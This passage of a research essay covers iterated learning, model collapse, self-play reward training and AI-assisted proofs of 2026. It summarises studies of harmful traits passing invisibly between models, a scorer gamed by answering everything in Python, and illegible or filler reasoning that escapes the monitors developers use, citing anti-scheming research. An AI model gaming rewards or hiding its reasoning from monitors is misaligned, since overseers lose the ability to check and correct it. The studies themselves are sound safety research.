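A teacher who speaks A produces the first kind of utterance nine times in ten, so the pupil adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.880. For the pupil of a B-speaker, the probability is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281. If p is the chance that the current speaker uses A, the chance for the next one is 0.880p + 0.281(1 − p). Repeating this step gives the following chances that a speaker uses A:

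| Generation | First teacher speaks A | First teacher speaks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.696 |

Both columns approach 0.7, where the chain stops changing, because 0.880 × 0.7 + 0.281 × 0.3 = 0.7. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Once teachers hold hypotheses in the proportions of the prior, their pupils see each kind of data exactly as often as the prior predicts, so on average the data leave the pupils' beliefs unchanged.

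Better teaching only slows the process down. If an utterance fits the teacher's language with probability 0.99, the chance that a pupil speaks A ten generations after a B-speaking teacher is only 0.27, but it eventually settles at 0.7 too. But if pupils never mistake one language for the other, the first teacher's language lasts forever.

Experiments with people fit this theory. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish and colleagues had people learn how one quantity depends on another, using each person's answers to teach the next. According to a later summary, the chains of learners settled within four generations on a straight line in which both quantities rise together, whatever relation they had started from. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013), Xu, Dowman and Griffiths taught people invented systems of colour words and found that passing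 the systems from person to person moved them towards patterns common in the world's languages.

In the two-language chain, each learner learns only from the previous one. The result changes if each learner also observes the world. Suppose A is now a false belief to which learners are inclined, such as Galen's claim that the lower jaw is two bones, and B is the truth. Each learner still hears one statement from the previous learner, but also makes one observation that supports the truth with probability 0.9. Although the learners' prior hasn't changed, this one observation per generation cuts the long-run chance of the false belief by more than half, from 0.70 to 0.32.

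### Learners who always choose the likeliest answer

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always adopt the hypothesis with the highest updated probability. In the chain with A and B, such a learner adopts whichever language fits the utterance. In the long run, A and B each prevail half the time, so the prior has less influence than it had with sampling.

But the same learners exaggerate the prior if the languages overlap. Suppose A and B describe half of all topics in the same way. An utterance about one of those topics gives the pupil no evidence of which language the teacher speaks, so a sampler adopts A 70 percent of the time, while a learner who picks the likeliest answer always adopts it. The pupil of a B-speaker then switches to A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the pupil of an A-speaker switches to B with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In the long run, the chance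 of A is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05), or about 0.92.

The calculation gives the same 0.92 if the prior for A is only 0.51. A preference too slight to notice in any one learner can therefore dominate a chain. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, likewise concluded that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. Mixing learners with different priors does not reliably prevent one bias from dominating. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes earlier work in which the stronger bias prevailed in some mixed chains.

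Language models can behave like either kind of learner. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature determines how closely its choices follow those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model samples directly from the probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.74 and 0.26 at a temperature of 0.8, and 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.3. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines both random and deterministic choices by language models. The distinction matters for predicting where a chain of models will end up.

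### A prior made of human text

A human learner's prior mixes innate tendencies with earlier experience, while a language model starting to learn from another model has a prior that comes largely from the human text it was already trained on. If the theorem applies even roughly, a chain of language models without an outside check should drift back towards that text.

Suppose a developer trains a model on carefully balanced stories about secretaries and executives, then trains a second model on the first one's stories, and so on. The balance will gradually disappear because it came only from the original stories, while the stereotype is part of the models' prior, which affects every generation. At low temperatures, the later stories may be more stereotyped than the human text was. GPT-4's tendency to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job suggests what such a prior may contain.

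The theorem assumes ideal learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to measure a language model's priors, notes that neural networks are still far from ideal. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the theory on two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Meta's LLaMA-2. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy then wrote the next 50,000. Starting from the same model each time matches the theory's assumption that all learners share one prior.

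The researchers measured compositionality, the tendency for sentences with similar meanings to have similar structures, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student". The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To check whether the early rise came only from the models tidying up messy text, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificially regular text. The score started at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation, then fell to 0.33. They argue that repeated learning first favours language that is easy to learn, then makes that language too simple to express much if nobody needs to communicate with it.

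Guo and colleagues prevented the decline by keeping the 70 percent of passages that scored highest on tests of comprehension, consistency and summarising. Keeping a random 70 percent did not sustain compositionality. A larger language model did the scoring, which is a weaker check than a game result or a measurement and introduced another set of human priors. The models also lost rare word forms before common ones, in a pattern that closely matched how people regularise language. These models are small by current standards, but their drift does not support the divergence premise, because they simplified language much as people do and then lost some of what made it useful.

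### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of what models lose when they train on earlier models' output. It defines model collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of their successors, which then learn a distorted picture of reality. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. Later, its output bears little resemblance to that data and is often much less varied. The main cause is that a finite sample misses some rare cases by chance. A model that is too simple for the data, or a training method that favours certain solutions, can add further errors.

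Chance alone can reduce variety when each model learns from the previous model's output. For example, a program could draw 10 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 10 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The centre of each new curve is the average of the 10 numbers, and its variance, a measure of spread, is their average squared distance from that centre. Because the centre is calculated from the same 10 numbers, it lies closer to them than the previous curve's centre does, so the new variance is on average only nine tenths of the previous one. After t generations the expected variance is 0.9<sup>t</sup> of the original, which is 35 percent after ten generations and 12 percent after twenty.

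Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total squared distance by 9 instead of 10, which keeps the expected variance constant. Yet Shumailov and colleagues, who used the corrected formula, proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average is misleading because a few chains with enormous variance offset the narrowing of nearly all the others. After twenty generations, a typical chain has about 10 percent of its original variance with the correction and about 1 percent without it.

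Larger samples slow this down greatly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations a bell curve takes to collapse is roughly proportional to the number of samples in each generation. A curve refitted to a million numbers each time would last something like a million generations. They also calculated how quickly a word disappears if each generation draws words at random in the proportions of the previous one. A word that occurs once in the original text has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation and about an 84 percent chance of disappearing by the tenth. A word that occurs ten times has about an 18 percent chance of disappearing by the tenth.

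This kind of error therefore mainly affects rare knowledge. New ideas are also rare when they first appear, so a chain of models is likely to lose any discovery that one of them makes, unless something makes successful ideas more common.

Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on the replacement, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text instead scored 20 to 28 points higher than the model trained on the real articles, so they predicted the articles much less well, though still better than the original model had before this training. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of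 the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

Later generations wrote more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also diverged from the first model by producing some sequences it would never have written, but these came from errors that had built up over the generations. The experiment may exaggerate the narrowing toward probable text, because the models wrote by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling.

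### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data in each generation, whereas new text on the web is added to the old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, then had each generation write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth generation one model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models' errors stayed level or fell.

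Models trained on the growing collection also saw more text, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an equally large set written entirely by machine. Performance still declined, but more slowly. The error grew faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

They explained the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the collection in generation i. It moves the fitted line by about 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds is about 1/i<sup>2</sup> as large. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however long it continues. With a growing but entirely synthetic collection, the added errors are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly without limit. Leaving out constants, the total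 error is:

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

Accumulating data worked less well for models that generated pictures of faces. These models still got worse, although much more slowly than they did without it. They still represented broad differences between faces but stopped producing details such as glasses.

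GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original children's stories, so the fixed collection that protected the later models in this experiment was not written directly by people. Those two models had learned from human text, though, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured success by how well each generation predicted more stories of the same kind. Their result shows how to avoid losing what the original data contained, but gives no reason to expect a chain of models to discover anything missing from it.

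### The dispute in 2026

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse only if errors keep growing. A model whose performance levels off too early has therefore collapsed by the first standard but not by the second. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a standard closer to the first, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

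*Position* (2025) criticises researchers for switching between definitions of collapse, sometimes within a single paper. For example, an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' work defined collapse as the loss of rare cases or of resemblance to the original data, but its bell-curve result concerned an error that grows without limit. Guo and colleagues mention a count of eight definitions in the literature.

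Researchers agree more about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that models need a high enough proportion of real data to stay stable. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models helps prevent a narrowing of ideas, but also cites earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse.

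The effect on the models people use is less clear. *Dream machine* (2026), a commentary on the creative industries, calls the published evidence on recent models "mixed" and notes that companies have mostly not disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out of their training data. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the proposed remedies require a developer to control the training loop, know which model produced the text, or have labels for it. Someone collecting unlabelled text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

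Neither side of the dispute gives much support to the independence premise. Pessimists argue that models get worse when they learn only from other models, while optimists argue that models can avoid this by continuing to train on the original data. For language models, that data is mainly human text, which carries human biases.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also inherit traits that nobody would notice in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that visibly referred to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model became fonder of owls too. Other traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, passed from teacher to student in the same way, and traits also passed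 through code and written-out reasoning.

Transfer depends mainly on the teacher and student starting from the same underlying model, or from closely matched ones. It generally failed between models with different origins. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of the result. If teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step on any of the teacher's output can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's.

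A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on x + y and its fondness for owls depends on x. Teacher and student both start with x = 0 and y = 0. A developer makes the teacher fond of owls by raising its x to 1, which also raises x + y to 1. The student then trains only to match the teacher's x + y. Both parameters affect that sum equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half its fondness for owls. In a student of a different design, whose fondness depended on x − y, the same training would leave the fondness at 0.

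The researchers chose the traits in these experiments, so no non-human trait emerged. But the traits passed between models by an unfamiliar route, since a person who read the numbers would learn nothing about owls. This makes the independence premise harder to defend for machine-generated data, because a developer cannot show that a dataset is free of human bias by checking it for biased statements. Using a teacher with a different origin seems to block this route, but a biased teacher of any origin can still pass on its bias openly in what it writes.

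### Machine culture

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the term "machine culture" in 2023. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) summarise it as the idea that machines can generate, transmit and select the variants from which culture evolves. People do these things too, so the proposal covers societies of people and machines as well as groups of machines.

AlphaGo is again the usual example of generation. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite its move 37 as a strategy "alien" to human culture. But AlphaGo learned from both human games and the results of its own games. Text generators are a weaker example because they mostly recombine existing material. Han and colleagues mention the hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair that an image generator can produce in seconds.

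Evidence so far suggests that, in everyday writing, machines narrow human culture more than they add to it. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish the loop in which models retrain on their own output from a social loop, which needs no retraining, in which people take up what models write. One study they cite estimates that language models helped write about 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases by late 2024. Another found that access to AI ideas made individual stories seem more creative but also more alike. In a third, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, so a machine passed one human culture's habits to members of another. These were mostly short experiments, so they do not show how language will change over decades.

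Groups of language models can also develop their own conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models and gave them points for choosing the same name from a list. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds, yet the whole population came to use a single name. The population settled on some names more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference at the start. A minority that kept using a different name could also change the population's convention once it was large enough.

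The preference that arose in the group is the most interesting result for the divergence premise, because testing one model at a time could not have revealed it. But the process is familiar from earlier naming games with people, who also settle on arbitrary conventions. The experiment has no bearing on the improvement premise, because one name works as well as another once everybody uses it, as with driving on the left or the right.

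Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offered a much larger setting in which to look for machine culture, but its posts are hard to interpret. The agents wrote about their human owners and appeared to found a religion. Their language models had learned from human writing about both subjects, and owners could tell their agents what to post. A strange post might therefore be an owner's idea or an imitation of human writing. To show that the agents had invented a custom themselves, a researcher would need to know what their owners had asked for and then see other agents adopt the custom without instructions.

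### Machine discoveries that people pass on

A machine's discovery could also survive among people. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 participants and a game in which players make ten moves through a network. Each move scores from −50 to +400 points. People tend to avoid early losses, but only players who accepted them could reach the moves worth 400 points.

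The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. They knew that some of the earlier players might be machines, but not which ones.

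In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the people who could learn from a machine chose to. People in nine of the fifteen mixed populations still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, but it died out in the other six. Between 30 and 50 percent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, so many of them understood it and were not just copying moves.

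Brinkmann and colleagues describe the strategy as effectively beyond human reach, and in this experiment it nearly was. But people are familiar with the idea of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, for example when they pay for an education. The researchers also designed the networks to penalise a known human bias, much as Dubey and colleagues did when they hid rewards away from the princess. The machines practised on 1,000 networks, whereas people in the first generation had five minutes and completed six networks. The machines' advantage may have come from practice as much as from freedom from human habits.

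Everyone in these populations could see who had scored well, which gave them an outside check that the chains of language models lacked. In a computer simulation of the experiment, populations that included machines were better able to keep a hard-to-discover strategy when members learned from the highest scorer, but not when they learned from a player chosen at random.

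## Language models rewarded for answers that can be checked

When language models learn only from each other's output, nothing outside the models corrects their mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can easily catch mistakes by comparing an answer with the known solution, running code against a set of tests, or verifying a proof line by line. Developers use these checks in a second stage of training, after a model has learned from human text. The model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the attempts that pass. This is the closest that language models come to AlphaZero's self-play.

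### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers usually showed a model worked examples of reasoning before training it with rewards, but DeepSeek left out the examples.

At each step of training, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, whatever the reasoning looks like. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.) The training method then compares each attempt with the others:

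advantage = r − average r for that problem

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the wording of the successful attempts more probable and the wording of the failed ones less probable. DeepSeek's version also rescales the advantages according to how much the rewards vary.

As training went on, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer attempts and more often rechecked a step or tried a second approach, though nobody had rewarded these habits directly. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the base model already wrote such passages before it received any rewards. It could have picked up the habit by learning to predict human text, in which people sometimes check their work, and the rewards then made the habit more common.

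People also supplied the problems, the solutions and the checker, and the model reasoned in human languages, so the independence premise does not hold for the starting point of this kind of training. A weaker version could still hold if the rewards let a model outgrow what it inherited, but the formula gives a reason to doubt this. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the average is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has about a 15 percent chance of at least one success in eight, but a model that would succeed once in a million attempts will almost never have a success to learn from.

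### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers study this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Suppose also that after reward training, it always solves 90 percent of the problems and never solves the rest.

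| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 90% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 90% |
| 114 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 90% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can no longer solve some problems that the base model would probably solve within 256 attempts.

Yang Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way when they tested real models on mathematics, programming and questions about images for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up over tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the rewards had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the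 range of what they tried.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so guessing does not explain all the correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By that standard, the trained model kept its lead on some tests even with many attempts. However, a language model judged the reasoning, so this check was weaker than the one on the answers.

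Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, like the one that kept the driving agents close to human drivers. The researchers periodically replaced the starting model with a recent copy of the trained one, so the model could keep moving away from the original. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original had failed on no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original handled well, the trained model's range narrowed, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

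These results are compatible. A short training run on problems the model can sometimes solve mainly makes it solve them more often. In a longer run, a model that has mastered easy puzzles may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and it can then learn from those successes.

On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability also starts to break down. Suppose an argument needs 100 correct steps and nobody can tell until the end whether it works. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete the argument about once in 38,000 attempts. One that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time would complete it nine times out of ten. The second model knows no step that the first does not, but only the second can do the task in practice. (The difference is smaller if a checker can test each step, because either model can then retry the steps that fail.)

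### Problems that a model sets itself

If a model learns most from problems just beyond its reach, it needs harder ones as it improves. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a language model that proposes its own small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It has to predict what a program will output for a given input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer runs the code to check whether each proposed task makes sense and whether each solution is right.

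The model also earns a reward for proposing tasks of suitable difficulty. If its attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, the proposal earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in one of four attempts earns 0.75.

"Absolute zero" means that the researchers collected no training problems from people. The model that proposes the problems had already learned from human text and code, and it writes in Python, which people designed. Running the code provides an outside check on whether the model has solved a problem, but it can't show whether the problem was worth solving.

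In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples from people. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The most varied models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1. A standard set of 175 example tasks scored 20.0, and requests generated with that whole set as a starting point scored 29.1, so the models wrote a narrower range of requests when they had no examples. The requests also differed markedly from model to model, which the researchers attribute to what each model had learned in its original training.

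### Why the gains stop

Training a model on problems it sets itself tends to help for a few rounds and then stop helping. Yu and colleagues report an experiment in which a small mathematical model's score on a set of tests rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and a larger model's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause in R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Challenger's reward is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, or one minus that share, whichever is smaller. A question on which half the attempts agree earns 0.5, the maximum, and one on which nine out of ten agree earns 0.1. The Challenger loses some of its reward if the question resembles others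 in the same batch.

The researchers found that the penalty for repetition fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty compared the wording of questions only within a batch, so the Challenger could repeat questions from earlier rounds or test the same skill in different words. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is worded differently from one about vehicles and their wheels, but the same pair of equations solves both. Li and colleagues call this apparent variety the "diversity illusion".

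Their remedy compares how questions are solved instead of how they are worded. A separate language model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so the questions about rabbits and vehicles produce nearly the same code. The Challenger loses reward if the program resembles any from the current round or earlier ones. The Solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30 percent of its training set. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

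| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds, whereas R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three. This is good evidence that hidden repetition caused part of R-Zero's stall. It is weaker evidence that the models gained new abilities, because the scores measure the share of attempts that succeed, which would also rise if the models used their old abilities more reliably.

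R-Zero and R-Diverse also lack Absolute Zero's outside check. They treat the Solver's most common answer as correct, so if six attempts out of ten make the same mistake, training reinforces it. That may be another reason for the stall, since Yu and colleagues attribute the fading gains in their experiment to errors that build up in such self-made answers. Absolute Zero practised on programming tasks but was tested on mathematics, so its lower scores in the table do not show that running code is a worse check than voting.

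Computers can't check the answers to most requests that people make of language models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a small model write its own instructions and follow them, while a second model scored the responses. On a test of following instructions, it did about as well as a model trained on an existing set of instructions. But some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one scoring model, the system learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not the request called for code. The researchers stabilised the training by adding a score for clarity, usefulness and whether a person would like the style. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, partly to stop it from writing meaningless instructions. Without a checker, the model's departures from human practice were mostly failures, and the researchers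 corrected them by bringing human expectations back into the training.

### Does the reasoning leave ordinary language?

Rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Silver and Sutton expected self-taught systems to find better ways of thinking than human language, and some trained models do write strangely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages within a single piece of reasoning. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), includes reasoning by OpenAI's o3 in which ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" appear where they make little sense.

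In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose had a language model grade how easy it was to follow the reasoning of a range of other models. Many models trained with rewards wrote passages that scored badly, especially on harder questions, and then gave a clear final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception, so reward training does not always have this effect. A grader that learned from human text may also mark down anything unfamiliar, including useful shorthand, so the grades are a better measure of how far the writing is from normal prose than of whether it contains ideas.

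To test whether the odd passages helped, Jose removed them and made a model answer from the readable parts alone. Its accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the model used the odd text. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right, which suggests that the strangeness itself brought no advantage.

Text can also help a model without meaning anything. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so writing more gives it more computation before it has to answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to write rows of dots in place of reasoning. With the dots, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately, but they learned to use the dots only with specially designed training. Some of the strange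 text that larger models write may work the same way, and some may be a harmless by-product that the reward did not penalize.

None of this is good evidence for the divergence premise yet. A mixture of Chinese and English is still human language, and a private abbreviation may stand for an ordinary idea. To find a non-human concept in such text, researchers would have to work out what a passage contributes and then show that people had no equivalent. Readable reasoning also matters because developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior.

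### OpenAI's results of October 2026

Results that people had tried and failed to reach are a better place to look for non-human ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from a model it had not released. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. The newsletter writer thezvi reports that the collection included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, and that the average budget was three hours of intensive computation per question.

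Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and a mathematician still needed to check them.

In the most startling result, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to X differs from the standard estimate by not much more than √X. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros are all at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

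Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said he had never expected to see that proved in his lifetime. But he told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the argument used "a lot of things that people had toyed with" without having the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Which of these they lacked matters for the restriction premise, because their training may explain a lack of courage, but a different education would not have helped if they lacked mental capacity.

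### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with an internal version of the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page statement and Lean code that thezvi puts at 17.4 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. The shorter of the two is 99.6 percent shorter than the original.

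The proof's original length had encouraged the idea that it was beyond human comprehension. Alpöge had reinforced that idea by writing that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke. He also acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments. A long proof can spell out familiar steps, repeat itself or take detours, so its length is weak evidence that it contains a concept people lack. Even the 76,000-line version may not be the shortest possible.

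Computers have checked the proof thoroughly. Lean uses a small program, called a kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented the checks on the original code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors, that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November.

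A kernel cannot check whether the statement at the top of a file is really the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had checked the wording. But the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the wording and the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to the version in Mathlib. The joint statement covered the original hypothesis but not the generalised one, which Alpöge also claims to have proved.

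Human understanding has come more slowly. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. By the end of November others had produced explanations of up to 1,687 pages. AI also wrote much of that material, and no independent mathematician had reviewed the whole argument, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

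### Familiar ideas or foreign ones?

Alpöge describes the proof as descended from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions in a related problem where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)<sup>2</sup> has a double zero at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, the equation has at most ten solutions.

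Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with calculus, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes long passages from the statement, in which Alpöge says that he and Claude used a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another, and number theorists have used such lifts for decades. Alpöge chose this direction after studying a simpler problem. Claude then proposed a chain of √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 steps for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs", but he added, "what else could it be?"

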